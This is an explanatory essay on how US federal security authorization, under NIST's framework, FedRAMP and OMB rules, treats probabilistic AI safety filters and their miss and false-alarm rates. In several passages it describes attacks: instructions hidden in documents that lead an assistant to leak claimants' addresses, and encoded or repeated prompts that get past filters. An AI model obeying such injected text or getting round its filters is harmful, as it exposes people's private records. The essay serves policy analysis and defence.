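# How government security authorization handles probabilistic AI safety filters

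## What is a safety filter, and what does a security authorization certify?

A safety filter is a classifier that scores an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those that score above a threshold. Developers put these filters around chat assistants, search tools and coding agents to stop requests for dangerous help, attempts to manipulate the model, and replies that leak private data. A security authorization is an official's decision to accept the risk of operating an information system. U.S. federal agencies must make that decision for the systems they use. For cloud services, they can use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks a service once so that many agencies can reuse the result.

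Safety filters and security authorization meet whenever an agency buys an AI service that contains a filter. Filters make mistakes at some rate, as their builders know. Authorization schemes developed around safeguards such as encryption and account lockouts, which an assessor can more or less find to be in place or missing. Many AI companies are now going through these schemes. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the first company to earn a mid-level certification under FedRAMP's new rules, and that Anthropic was among the providers of nearly 100 products that had begun the process. Some official titles in this area have changed because of a September 2026 executive order, which Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*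 tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI.

### From score to decision

An input filter scores each prompt before the model receives it. If the service also gives the model web pages, uploaded documents or the results of other software, a careful provider filters those too, since an attacker can hide instructions in them. An output filter scores the model's reply. Many services display a reply while the model is still producing it, so the output filter has to score partial text repeatedly, and the service cuts the reply off if the score gets too high. Both kinds of filter are separate from the model's training to refuse certain requests, so a provider can replace either the filter or the model without changing the other.

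The classifier may be a small language model trained on labelled examples, a large general-purpose model with written instructions for classifying each text, or a lightweight statistical test on the internal activations of the model it guards. Each type gives a text x a score s(x) from 0 to 1. The service blocks x if s(x) is greater than a threshold t and lets it through otherwise. Real products often have a separate score and threshold for each category of harm, but they apply the same rule to each.

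Suppose an agency runs an assistant that answers questions about benefits, and 10,000 prompts arrive in a week. Reviewers later go through all of them and conclude that the filter should have blocked 200, mostly attempts to get at other people's records. With the threshold at 0.80, the week comes out like this:

| | Score above 0.80: blocked | Score 0.80 or below: let through |
|---|---|---|
| Should be blocked (200) | 170 correct blocks | 30 misses |
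| Acceptable (9,800) | 98 false alarms | 9,702 correct passes |

The miss rate is the share of inputs or outputs that should be blocked but that the filter lets through, which here is 30 of 200, or 15 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable ones that the filter blocks, which is 98 of 9,800, or 1 percent. The two rates have different denominators. Because acceptable prompts far outnumber the rest, a 1 percent false alarm rate means that 98 of the 268 blocked prompts, more than a third, were acceptable. Overall accuracy is a poor summary for the same reason. This filter is right about 98.7 percent of prompts, and a filter that blocked nothing would be right about 98 percent.

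Changing the threshold trades misses against false alarms. At 0.50, the filter might miss only 10 of the 200 prompts it should block (5 percent) while blocking 490 acceptable ones (also 5 percent). At 0.95, it might miss 60 (30 percent) and block about 20 acceptable ones (0.2 percent). Any text that scores above a high threshold also scores above a lower one, so raising t can never lower the miss rate or raise the false alarm rate. Reducing both together takes a better classifier, or more context for the same one, such as the whole conversation instead of the last message.

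Choosing t therefore means deciding which mistake is worse, and customers will reasonably differ. A benefits office may care most about not turning claimants away, while a laboratory that handles pathogen data may accept many false alarms. The threshold is a number in a configuration file, so a provider can change it without changing the classifier. In the example, raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 doubles the miss rate. This complicates any scheme that must define which updates a provider has to report.

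Many services run an input filter and an output filter together, and their combined error rates depend on how much the two filters' errors overlap. If each filter missed 15 percent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, and these errors were independent, only 2.25 percent of harmful exchanges would get past both filters, while false alarms would nearly double to just under 2 percent. In practice the misses are likely to overlap more than this, because a disguised request (written in code, say, or as fiction) tends to draw a reply in the same disguise, and two filters trained on similar examples will probably both miss it.

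All of these rates also depend on someone's judgement of what the filter should block. Two reviewers with the same written policy will disagree about some prompts. When the filter lets one of those prompts through, one reviewer will count it as a miss and the other as a correct pass.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People who call a safety filter probabilistic may have any of three things in mind, and they call for different remedies.

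One is computation that varies between runs, so that the same text can get different scores. If the filter is a generative model that writes out a verdict, the software may pick each word partly at random. Even without this randomness, graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order depending on what other work they are handling, and rounding then shifts the score slightly. A text that scored 0.7999 may score 0.8001 on the next run. Engineers can remove nearly all of this variation by turning off the random choice of words and fixing the order of the arithmetic, though this usually slows the filter.

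Another is that a fixed function errs at some rate. A filter with fixed weights (the numbers that a classifier learns in training) and fully reproducible computation is a deterministic function, so the same text always gets the same score and the same decision. In the benefits example, each of the 30 missed prompts would get through every time anyone sent it. The 15 percent is a probability only because the prompts that arrive vary. The miss rate is P(s(x) ≤ t | x should be blocked), with x drawn from some population of texts, and the figure has no meaning unless that population is specified. An attacker does not draw prompts at random. Someone who finds one harmful prompt that passes can send it repeatedly, and the filter will miss it every time until someone changes the filter. Reproducible computation does not prevent this, but it does help an investigator replay the failure.

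The last is performance shift, a change over time in the miss rate or the false alarm rate, whether or not the filter itself has changed. For example, if users start writing in another language or a new way of disguising requests spreads online, a filter's miss rate could rise from 15 percent in March to 40 percent in June even though its weights are unchanged. FedRAMP's term "drift" is narrower. FedRAMP (2026), in the definitions to its new rules, defines it as changes to an information resource that take it away from its "intended and assessed state", and lists changes to configurations, deployed software, privileges, running processes and availability as common forms. A filter that nobody has altered has not drifted in that sense, even if it now performs much worse.

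This ambiguity already appears in official text. FedRAMP defines "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable data that records a factual and reproducible observation of a system. It excludes "probabilistic inferences" as a source of such data but does not define "probabilistic", so readers have to work out which of the three meanings it intended. When a reproducible filter scores a text, the score is a repeatable fact about the filter, but it is still a fallible guess about the text.

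### How an agency authorizes a system

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the decision process for federal agencies in Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2 (2018). The process, called the Risk Management Framework, has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, and monitor.

For the benefits assistant, the steps would run roughly as follows. The agency prepares by naming the people responsible and drawing the boundary of the system. It categorizes the system as low, moderate or high according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. An assistant with access to claimants' files would probably be moderate. The agency then selects a control baseline, a starting set of safeguards for that category from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and tailors it by adding, dropping or adjusting controls. One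 control, SI-10 (information input validation), calls for the system to check that what people enter is valid. The agency and its suppliers implement the controls and write down how. Next, an assessor examines the documents, interviews staff and tests the system. For moderate and high systems, the assessor must be independent, with no stake in the result.

The results go to the authorizing official, a senior person in the agency with the authority to take responsibility for the consequences. This official may delegate the preparation but not the decision. The official decides whether the risk that remains, given the controls and their known shortcomings, is acceptable in light of the agency's need for the system. The official can grant an authorization to operate, attach conditions to it, or refuse it. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and the matter goes back to the official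 if a serious enough problem emerges.

A filter with a 15 percent miss rate fits some of these steps better than others. Under SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide for assessors, each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". An assessor can easily establish that a filter exists, that every prompt passes through it and that the threshold is 0.80. But there is no obvious way to turn 15 percent into either finding unless someone has already written down a tolerable rate. The authorizing official's job is to accept residual risk, and a miss rate is a fairly ordinary way to describe that risk. The framework as a whole can therefore accommodate a safeguard that sometimes fails, but it is difficult to get a meaningful number from the assessor to the official.

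### What FedRAMP certifies

If every agency followed this process alone for every cloud service, a provider with 50 agency customers would face 50 assessments of much the same software. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, traces the program to a December 2011 memorandum intended to speed up cloud adoption and spare agencies this duplicated effort. Congress put the program into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing and property agency, and covers cloud services that process unclassified information, according to the statute reproduced on its site. The 2024 memorandum replaced the earlier program with what FedRAMP describes as "a new program with the same name" and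 different authority.

Agencies can reuse the assessment in a FedRAMP package because section 3613(e) of title 44 of the US Code requires them to presume that it is adequate for use in their own authorizations. They therefore need not repeat the assessor's work. The same section leaves each agency responsible for the security of what it uses, so its own official must still sign the authorization.

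For years, FedRAMP's approval was called a "FedRAMP authorization". As a result, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government mistook it for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole government. It is now called a FedRAMP certification. This fits the US Code, which already defined a FedRAMP authorization as "a certification" that a service has completed the program's process. Until 2010, NIST also used the phrase "certification and accreditation", in which certification meant the technical assessment and accreditation meant the official's decision. FedRAMP has returned to something close to that split.

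The difference matters for a filter because risk depends on use. If one agency uses the benefits assistant to draft public leaflets and another connects it to case files, both rely on the same certification and evidence package. A 15 percent miss rate on attempts to extract personal records would hardly matter to the first agency but might rule out the assistant for the second. Only each agency's authorizing official can make that judgment, and only if the package contains the miss rate or enough information to calculate it.

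### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP released its current rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, on 24 June 2026 and announced it the next day in *Propelling Change* (2026). The rulebook gathers into one place guidance that had been scattered across long narrative documents and FAQs, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*. The official version is machine-readable, and the web pages are a convenience for human readers.

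FedRAMP certification comes in two types. The older type, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53 and requires a provider to account for a baseline of controls from that catalogue. Under the newer type, 20x, a provider is instead assessed against Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes with titles such as "Restricting Network Traffic" and "Automating Account Management". FedRAMP describes the difference as one between documented plans and measured outcomes. There are also two paths to certification. On the program path, the provider deals directly with FedRAMP. On the agency path, which is now available only for Rev5, an agency sponsor first issues its own authorization to operate.

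Under either type, the provider submits a package with three main parts: an overview, a sample of the regular report that customers will receive, and a Security Decision Record. This record replaces the System Security Plan, the long narrative document at the centre of the old process. FedRAMP reasons that a provider's plans are "not particularly relevant" and that agencies need a record of what the provider actually decided. Each entry covers how the provider addresses a control or indicator, why it chose that approach, what risk remains for customers, what the assessors found, and the supporting evidence. A filter's miss rate would belong under the remaining risk, if a control or indicator covers the filter.

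In a smaller change in the same direction, FedRAMP has replaced plans of action and milestones, which listed faults awaiting repair, with a list of accepted weaknesses. Its reason was that providers had mostly used the plans to tolerate faults for long periods anyway. The change makes FedRAMP more open about safeguards that everyone knows are imperfect.

FedRAMP has four certification classes, A to D, for different levels of assurance. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and A is a new entry-level class. FedRAMP dropped the old names because they properly describe an agency's own system, which the agency must categorize itself, whatever cloud services the system uses. The requirements below come from FedRAMP's certification ruleset (FedRAMP, 2026). The last column combines Will's count of 3 November 2026 with a later update on class D from *FedRAMP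 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (Lazarus Alliance, 2026), a compliance firm's post.

| Class | Nearest old level | Outside assessment | Automated checks per indicator (20x) | History of indicator metrics (20x) | Full 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry grade) | Recent audit under another accepted scheme | Optional | Optional | Seven |
| B | Low | Independent, under 3 months old | At least one, recommended | Recommended | None; 12 from the pilot |
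| C | Moderate | Independent, under 3 months old | At least two | 6 months | One (Perplexity) |
| D | High | Independent, under 3 months old | At least four | 18 months | None; pilot delayed to January 2027 |

For class A, the accepted outside audits include a SOC 2 Type II report, a common private-sector audit of a company's controls over a period of months. Class A is meant to be temporary. According to FedRAMP (2026), once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to class B or higher. For the other classes, an independent assessor (formerly called a "third-party assessment organization") has to do new work, though a provider can update an assessment up to nine months old by having an assessor review what has changed since. FedRAMP itself is the final assessor.

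The columns on automated checks and metrics show what "measured outcomes" means in practice. A class C provider needs at least two automated methods for checking each indicator, and six months of results. A new service without that history must have the automation running and commit to building the history up. FedRAMP mainly asks for a history of whether each indicator's checks passed, so a filter's miss rate would appear only if the provider tied the filter to an indicator and chose to measure that rate. Even so, an error rate seems to fit more naturally here than in a written plan.

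The change from Rev5 to 20x will take years. In the list below, the December 2026 date comes from *Time for a Change* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the last date comes from FedRAMP's summary of the changes, and the rest come from FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* and *Important Deadlines*.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | New 20x applications must follow the rules; early adoption opens for everyone else |
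| 3 August 2026 | 20x class A applications open |
| 31 August 2026 | 20x class B and C applications open |
| 7 December 2026 | Providers must have adopted the rules on detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules become mandatory for all, with some grace periods |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications |
| 1 February 2028 | All grace periods end; services that do not fully comply lose certification |
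| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date |

Crowell & Moring treat the end of 2028 as the date when existing Rev5 certifications lapse, but FedRAMP says only that they will last at least that long, unless it receives other instructions. Either way, an AI provider that applies before June 2027 may still be able to choose Rev5, though it cannot seek program certification of both types for the same service. Agencies will be relying on both types well into 2028, so the government's treatment of a safety filter has to be worked out separately for the SP 800-53 controls and the Key Security Indicators.

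## Does a safety filter count as a security control?

US security law protects information and the systems that hold it. The federal information security statute, in title 44 of the US Code, addresses unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction, and lists three properties to preserve. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information, integrity means nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability means people can get to it when they need it. The low, moderate and high security categories, as FedRAMP defines them following NIST, reflect what losing any of these properties could do to an organization's operations or assets, or to individuals. Harm to people therefore counts if it results from such a loss.

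Much of what safety filters do has no obvious connection with these properties. In the benefits assistant, for example, the injection filter scores the documents and web pages that the assistant reads, and blocks any that contain hidden instructions, such as an order to copy claimants' addresses into a web link that the attacker controls. The weapons filter scores prompts and replies, and blocks explanations of how to make a nerve agent. The two filters differ much more in law than in engineering. They could share an architecture and a threshold, or be two categories of a single classifier, and each could have a miss rate of 15 percent.

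### Two filters under FedRAMP's definitions

FedRAMP takes its definition of "vulnerability" from title 6 of the US Code. A vulnerability is an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of" controls against an unauthorized effort to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information. FedRAMP says this includes gaps in the Rev5 controls and the Key Security Indicators.

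The injection filter addresses a weakness that closely fits this definition. Language models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear, including in a document they were only supposed to summarize. That tendency is an attribute of software, and an attacker can exploit it to bypass the rules on who may see claimants' files, causing a loss of confidentiality. In FedRAMP's terms, this is a "partially mitigated vulnerability" because the filter reduces the risk without removing it. To call it fully mitigated, the provider would have to show that the likelihood or impact of exploitation had become negligible, which would be hard with a 15 percent miss rate. If an attacker tried ten differently worded instructions and the filter's errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker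 would probably do better. FedRAMP's definition of an internet-reachable vulnerability also covers resources that have no direct connection to the internet but act on material from it, which fairly describes an assistant that reads a web page containing malicious instructions. These classifications affect how quickly a provider has to respond.

On a plain reading, by contrast, the weapons filter's 15 percent miss rate is not a vulnerability. Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the filter misses the request, and the model answers from what it learned in training. The answer may be far more dangerous than a leaked address, but no agency record has leaked, nobody has changed any data, and the service is still running. Nobody has made an unauthorized effort against the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything.

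The best textual case against the view that only the injection filter is clearly a security control comes from the title 44 definition of "incident", which FedRAMP quotes. The definition covers events that jeopardize confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, but it also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". An agency employee who asks the office assistant for a nerve agent recipe has almost certainly broken the acceptable use policy. The request is therefore an incident even though no information was at risk, and a tool that catches such requests seems to be doing security work.

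I think this argument establishes less than it seems to, though it does establish something.

The employee breaks the policy by sending the request, whether or not the filter blocks it, so the definition supports treating the filter as a way to detect incidents more than a way to prevent them. The definition also doesn't cover misses in which the user did nothing wrong, as when a chemist asks a legitimate question and the model's answer includes too much. Taken alone, it would also be too broad, since acceptable use policies forbid gambling and running a private business too, and few people would call every tool that enforces a workplace rule a security control.

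The statute guards against unauthorized use of a system in order to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. One could argue that a safety filter counts as a security control because someone who tricks an agency's assistant into giving weapons advice is using the system without authorization, but that argument still depends on the same three properties.

Even if a weapons request is an incident, the provider may not have to report it to FedRAMP. A "FedRAMP reportable incident" is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. FedRAMP defines that data as what an agency and its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service, and excludes telemetry that the provider generates. The prompts are therefore federal customer data, but the filter's scores for them probably are not. On this wording, the provider must report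 a prompt injection that leaks claimants' files, but not a nerve agent recipe that the model wrote from its training.

Whether a filter protects security in the legal sense, however, depends on where the dangerous information comes from and who is allowed to have it, not on its subject matter. At a laboratory that stores restricted pathogen data, an assistant might use the laboratory's own files to explain how to make a weapon. If the user has no right to see those files, the reply is a breach of confidentiality, and the weapons filter protects the files just as the injection filter protects claimants' addresses. A provider that sells one service to both agencies therefore cannot settle the question for both at once.

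Under these definitions, the injection filter clearly falls within security law. The weapons filter's status is less clear, and it is easier to defend as a detector than as a barrier. The definitions do not specify which safeguards a provider must account for. FedRAMP does that through "FedRAMP Practices", its term for the safeguards it expects to be in place, expressed as Rev5 controls or Key Security Indicators. The practical test is therefore whether a filter matches one of those controls or indicators.

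### The control-by-control map

The phrases below are quoted from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), except the SC-7 entry, which is a paraphrase. The last column shows which certification classes include each control in FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, an optional addition that strengthens a control.

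| Control | Operative phrase | What a filter can satisfy | What it cannot do | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | "Check the validity of the following information inputs" | Check every prompt and document before the model reads it | Compare free text with a fixed format, or stop every injection | C, D |
| SI-15, output filtering | "consistent with the expected content" | Withhold suspect replies and raise an alert | Supply a definition of the expected reply | None |
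| AC-4, information flow | "Enforce approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information" | Block text by its content at a set point | Enforce the policy on text that it misses | C, D |
| SI-3, malicious code | "detect and eradicate malicious code" | Recognize some hostile instructions without a known signature | Replace ordinary malware scanning | B, C, D |
| SI-4, monitoring | "Attacks and indicators of potential attacks" | Feed its alerts into the monitoring system | Reveal attacks that it scored as harmless | B, C, D |
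| SI-8, spam | "detect and act on unsolicited messages" | Cover incoming mail, if the service handles any | Cover prompts, which the service invites | C, D |
| SI-8(3), learning spam filters | "with a learning capability" | Serve the same purpose for mail, if it learns from users | Cover prompts, for the same reason | None |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control communications at managed interfaces | Inspect content that crosses the boundary | Replace firewalls and separate networks | B, C, D |
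| AC-25, reference monitor | "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing" | Sit on every path to the model | Undergo a complete test | None |

Whether a filter satisfies a control depends largely on the control's verb. An assessor could fairly mark a control as satisfied if it requires the system to "check" inputs or "monitor" for attacks, even if the filter misses 15 percent of attacks. Some enhancements use "prevent" in an absolute sense, and such a filter cannot meet that requirement.

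NIST's discussion of the base control SI-10 gives the example of a form field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so "387" and "abc" are invalid. There is no such rule for a prompt. But the discussion also recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter (a program that carries out commands), so that it does not mistake content for commands, and an injection filter does something very similar for a language model. Enhancement SI-10(6) is stricter, and its full text is "Prevent untrusted data injections." NIST suggests interfaces that keep data apart from code, which is how database software stops commands typed into a search box from running. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because their instructions and the documents they read arrive as one stream of text. A filter only lowers the rate of successful injections, so it does not meet SI-10(6). FedRAMP's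 baselines leave that enhancement out, so a provider only has to meet the base control, whose wording is easier for a filter to satisfy.

It may not have to mention the filter even then. SI-10 applies only to the inputs an organization specifies, and FedRAMP requires the provider to specify them and record its choices. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* sets required values for some controls but not for SI-10. One provider could list prompts and retrieved documents among its inputs, and an assessor would then examine the filter every year, because SI-10 is assessed annually. Another could list only form fields and API parameters. Both could pass, and an agency that saw only the word "satisfied" could not tell which inputs the provider had listed.

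SI-15 is the control that best fits an output filter. NIST describes its purpose as detecting extraneous content, preventing it from being displayed and alerting monitoring tools. NIST's example is a database attack that makes a program return results it shouldn't. "Expected content" is easy to define for a program that looks up postcodes, but for an assistant that can write a letter, a poem or a spreadsheet formula, someone has to write down what it should not produce, which amounts to writing a content policy. Few providers will have a reason to write one for an assessor, because none of the baselines include SI-15. The baselines are minimum lists, so providers may still add the control voluntarily. But FedRAMP counts gaps in controls as vulnerabilities, so a provider that adds SI-15 to its record may receive more findings.

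### How the catalogue treats detectors that make mistakes

Security officials have accepted fallible detectors for decades, and the clearest evidence in the baselines is SI-3, the control for malicious code protection. NIST's discussion of the control includes "artificial intelligence techniques that use heuristics" for code that has no known signature. SI-3 requires the organization to address false positives and their effect on the system's availability. These false positives are false alarms, whereas FedRAMP uses "false positive vulnerability" for a reported weakness that turns out not to be exploitable.

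The control has no matching requirement for misses. Where detection fails, according to NIST, organizations rely on other safeguards, such as secure coding, careful purchasing and monitoring. This approach is sensible, and it explains how antivirus software can pass a yes-or-no assessment. The assessor can establish that the scanner is running, receives updates and quarantines what it finds, without anyone having to state what share of new malware it catches. Enhancement SI-3(6) adds a test in which staff introduce a harmless file that the scanner should recognize and check that it raises the alarm. A provider could test a safety filter the same way with a harmless prompt, but the result would show only that the filter was switched on and would provide no information about the 15 percent. FedRAMP's baselines also omit SI-3(6).

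It is debatable whether hidden instructions count as malicious code. NIST's examples are viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware, which are all software. Plain text can have the same effect on a language model, so it is reasonable to treat hidden instructions as similar, but an assessor who accepted this would still expect conventional scanning of uploaded files.

The closest precedent for a safety filter is in the spam control. Under SI-8(3), an organization uses spam protection that can learn, and NIST gives the example of Bayesian filters that adjust their parameters when users mark messages as spam or legitimate. A simple Bayesian filter starts with the odds that any message is spam, and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

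odds of spam = prior odds × the product, over the words in the message, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

Suppose one message in five is spam, which gives prior odds of 0.25. Users have marked 100 messages of each kind, and the word "refund" appears in 20 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones. The ratio for "refund" is 0.20/0.02, or 10, so based on that word alone the odds rise to 2.5, a 71 percent probability of spam. Users then mark 8 more messages containing "refund" as legitimate. The word has now appeared in 10 of 108 legitimate messages, so its ratio drops to about 2.2 and the probability falls to 35 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the filter now allows a message it would have blocked before, even though no engineer has released an update.

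This spam filter is a classifier with a score, a threshold, a miss rate and a false alarm rate, and its parameters change while it is in use. Most safety filters are more stable, since their weights stay fixed between releases. Because NIST lists this filter as a security control, it is hard to argue that a probabilistic filter cannot in principle be one. The listing also weakens the argument that a control must directly protect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Spam can carry malware or clog a mail server, but most of it is merely unwanted, and the filter classifies it by its content.

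The precedent has limits. A missed spam message usually wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time, so tolerating those misses is little evidence that misses are acceptable where claimants' files or nerve agents are involved. NIST also gives no tolerable error rate and no method for measuring error rates. SI-8(3) refers to identifying legitimate traffic more effectively, and SI-3 refers to false positives, so both mainly address blocking too much. SI-8 is in the class C and D baselines, but its learning enhancement, SI-8(3), is in no baseline. FedRAMP's guidance on SI-8 covers only the authentication of email that a service sends on the government's behalf, not how well a filter classifies anything.

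NIST recognizes failure as a matter of degree elsewhere in the catalogue. Under SI-13, an organization determines the mean time to failure of chosen components, and the discussion of SI-14 includes the assumption that "a percentage of attacks will be successful" over a long enough period. Neither control is in the FedRAMP baselines. Mean time to failure also describes a component that breaks down, not one that works as designed and is sometimes wrong.

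### Filters that guard a boundary

AC-4 covers filters in more detail than any other control in the catalogue. NIST wrote most of AC-4's enhancements for cross-domain systems, which pass information between networks with different security rules, such as from a classified network to an unclassified one. Several closely resemble a design for an AI safety filter. AC-4(8) calls for policy filters that may check for specific words or hidden content. AC-4(9) provides for human review where a fully automated decision is impossible, and AC-4(28) provides for a single sequence of filters that no message can bypass.

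AC-4(27) calls for redundant and independent filters, but it fits AI safety filters less well than it appears to. NIST defines independence as different code and different supporting libraries, running in separate processes. Two safety filters from different companies would meet that definition even if they largely missed the same content. NIST also maintains, in its discussion of trusted components under SA-8(9), that layers of defence do not make the whole more trustworthy than its least trustworthy part. This is compatible with calling for redundant filters, since a second filter can reduce misses without giving anyone grounds for certainty about those that remain.

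The FedRAMP baselines include only two AC-4 enhancements. AC-4(21), for classes C and D, concerns keeping information flows separate. AC-4(4), for class D alone, requires that encrypted information not bypass the organization's flow controls, and NIST extends "encrypted" to encoded data that the filter does not recognize. Attackers try to get past safety filters by writing requests in ciphers or other encodings. If a class D provider names its safety filter as a flow control mechanism, it must decode encoded prompts, block them or end the session. It can avoid that requirement by naming something else, such as the network gateway.

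SC-7 presents a similar choice. It usually covers network equipment, but a filter that inspects everything passing between the internet and the model could be part of a boundary defence. The enhancement SC-7(18), "Fail Secure", which applies to classes C and D, would then be important. When a filter crashes or takes too long to answer, the provider has to decide whether the service waits, refuses the prompt or carries on without a score. Carrying on without a score would fit poorly with a control called "Fail Secure". An assessor can test this without statistics by switching the filter off and seeing what the service does.

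Classes C and D also have SI-6, under which a provider verifies "the correct operation" of the security functions it has named and alerts someone when a test fails. A provider could name the filter as one of these functions and test it with a fixed set of labelled prompts. But FedRAMP doesn't define correct operation, so the provider would have to decide how many misses make a failed test.

AC-25 sets a much higher standard. It calls for a reference monitor, the part of a system that decides every request for access, and engineers must be able to examine it completely. A safety filter can meet part of this standard, because the provider can route every prompt through it and use cryptographic checks to show that nobody has tampered with its weights. But a classifier may have billions of weights, and it could receive far too many different texts to list. Even a small statistical test on a model's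 internal activations depends on the model that produces them, so it is less simple than it looks. With current methods, no one can assure that the analysis of such a filter is complete. The baselines do not require AC-25, but a filter's failure to meet it is a good reason not to make the filter the only thing between an attacker and an agency's records. If an assistant has no permission to open a claimant's file, it cannot leak the file even when the filter misses an injection.

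### The nearest Key Security Indicators

Under 20x, the provider addresses indicators instead of controls. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), including changes up to 31 October 2026, lists 46 indicators in ten groups. None mentions AI, a model's behaviour, prompts or generated content. FedRAMP revised the links between indicators and SP 800-53 controls on 13 October but added no AI wording.

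Some indicators are broad enough to cover a filter. The last column below lists only related controls that are in the map above or are enhancements of controls in it.

| Indicator | Outcome, in brief | Bearing on a filter | Related controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSI-CNA-RVP, Reviewing Protections | The provider keeps reviewing how effective its protection is against denial of service and "other unwanted activity" | The widest wording; could cover both filters | SI-8, SI-8(2), SC-7(18) |
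| KSI-CNA-RNT, Restricting Network Traffic | Resources limit inbound and outbound traffic | Fits the injection filter if prompts count as traffic | SI-10, SI-8, and parts of SI-4 and SC-7 |
| KSI-CNA-MAT, Minimizing Attack Surface | Resources expose as little as possible to attack | Supports limits on what the model can reach more than it supports filtering | SI-10 and parts of SC-7 |
| KSI-SVC-SIN, Securing Information | Encryption or other means protect information from unwanted access or modification | Fits the injection filter; does not fit the weapons filter | SI-4(18), SC-7(18) |
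| KSI-IAM-ELP, Ensuring Least Privilege | Each user or device reaches only what it needs | Treats the filter as a backstop at most | AC-4, SI-3 |
| KSI-MLA-RVL, Reviewing Logs | The provider reviews and audits its logs | Covers the filter's alerts, if the provider logs them | SI-4, SI-4(4) |

KSI-CNA-RVP is the indicator with the most room for a safety filter. FedRAMP does not define "unwanted activity", and its rule for undefined terms is to use the plain meaning. A request for a nerve agent recipe is unwanted activity in the ordinary sense, so a provider could cite its weapons filter here. The related controls suggest a narrower intention, because they deal with denial of service, boundary devices that fail, spam and the reconfiguration of systems during an incident, all familiar kinds of network abuse. But one of them is SI-8, so the spam filter carries over into 20x under this same indicator.

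The indicator's wording also has an advantage over the Rev5 controls, because it concerns how effective the protection is, and a miss rate measures that directly. A class C provider could run labelled attack prompts through the filter every week as one of its automated checks, and its six months of history would then include the results. But it could also satisfy the indicator with checks on its denial-of-service defences and never mention the filter. The stated outcome is only that the provider reviews effectiveness, with no minimum level. On the wording alone, a provider could find a 40 percent miss rate every week and still show that it had carried out the review, although an assessor would presumably ask what it did next.

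FedRAMP does not link two of the controls in the map, SI-15 and AC-25, to any indicator. Output filtering, the function that most people associate with AI safety, therefore has no explicit place in 20x. Coverage is even thinner for class A, where FedRAMP requires information on only seven indicators. These include Restricting Network Traffic and Securing Information but not Reviewing Protections.

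FedRAMP recommends applying every indicator to everything within the assessed scope, which includes the filter because it is an information resource like any other software in the service. An assessor can therefore ask who may change the threshold, whether the provider logs such changes, and whether the weights in use are the ones the provider approved. These questions have factual answers, and they matter because changing a single number can double the miss rate. But they only cover how well the filter itself is protected, so a provider could answer all of them well and still have a filter that hardly works.

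### High-impact AI and the agency's own duties

The federal rules that come closest to a test of whether an AI system works well enough for the people it affects are not part of FedRAMP but of memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to govern how agencies use AI. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses.

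Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. An agency without access to the vendor's model or code can test by sending queries and observing the outputs. The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on people, and who accepts the remaining risk. After deployment, it must monitor performance and look for harm, including harm caused by changes in the system or its surroundings. The other practices cover operator training, human oversight, appeals by affected people, and feedback from users and the public. If a high-impact use does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

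Whether the benefits assistant is high-impact depends on how the agency uses it. An assistant that explains opening hours and eligibility rules is probably not high-impact. If caseworkers rely on its output to grant or refuse claims, it almost certainly is, and the agency has to examine the filter's errors too. False alarms might matter as much as misses. The 98 acceptable prompts that the filter blocks in a week could come disproportionately from claimants who write in a second language or who describe violence at home. A test of the system's effects on people should detect that pattern, but security assessors have no particular reason to check for it.

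This dependence on use is the main reason the duties fall on agencies. A provider cannot carry out an impact assessment for a decision it will never see. The US Code's presumption of adequacy applies to FedRAMP's security assessment, so the certification cannot replace a judgement about fairness or harm to the public. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), released for public preview in May 2026, requires agencies to use the existing certification package when they make authorization decisions. The rules for the package's contents do not require a provider to supply the results an agency would want for its OMB duties, but the agency can ask for them in its contract.

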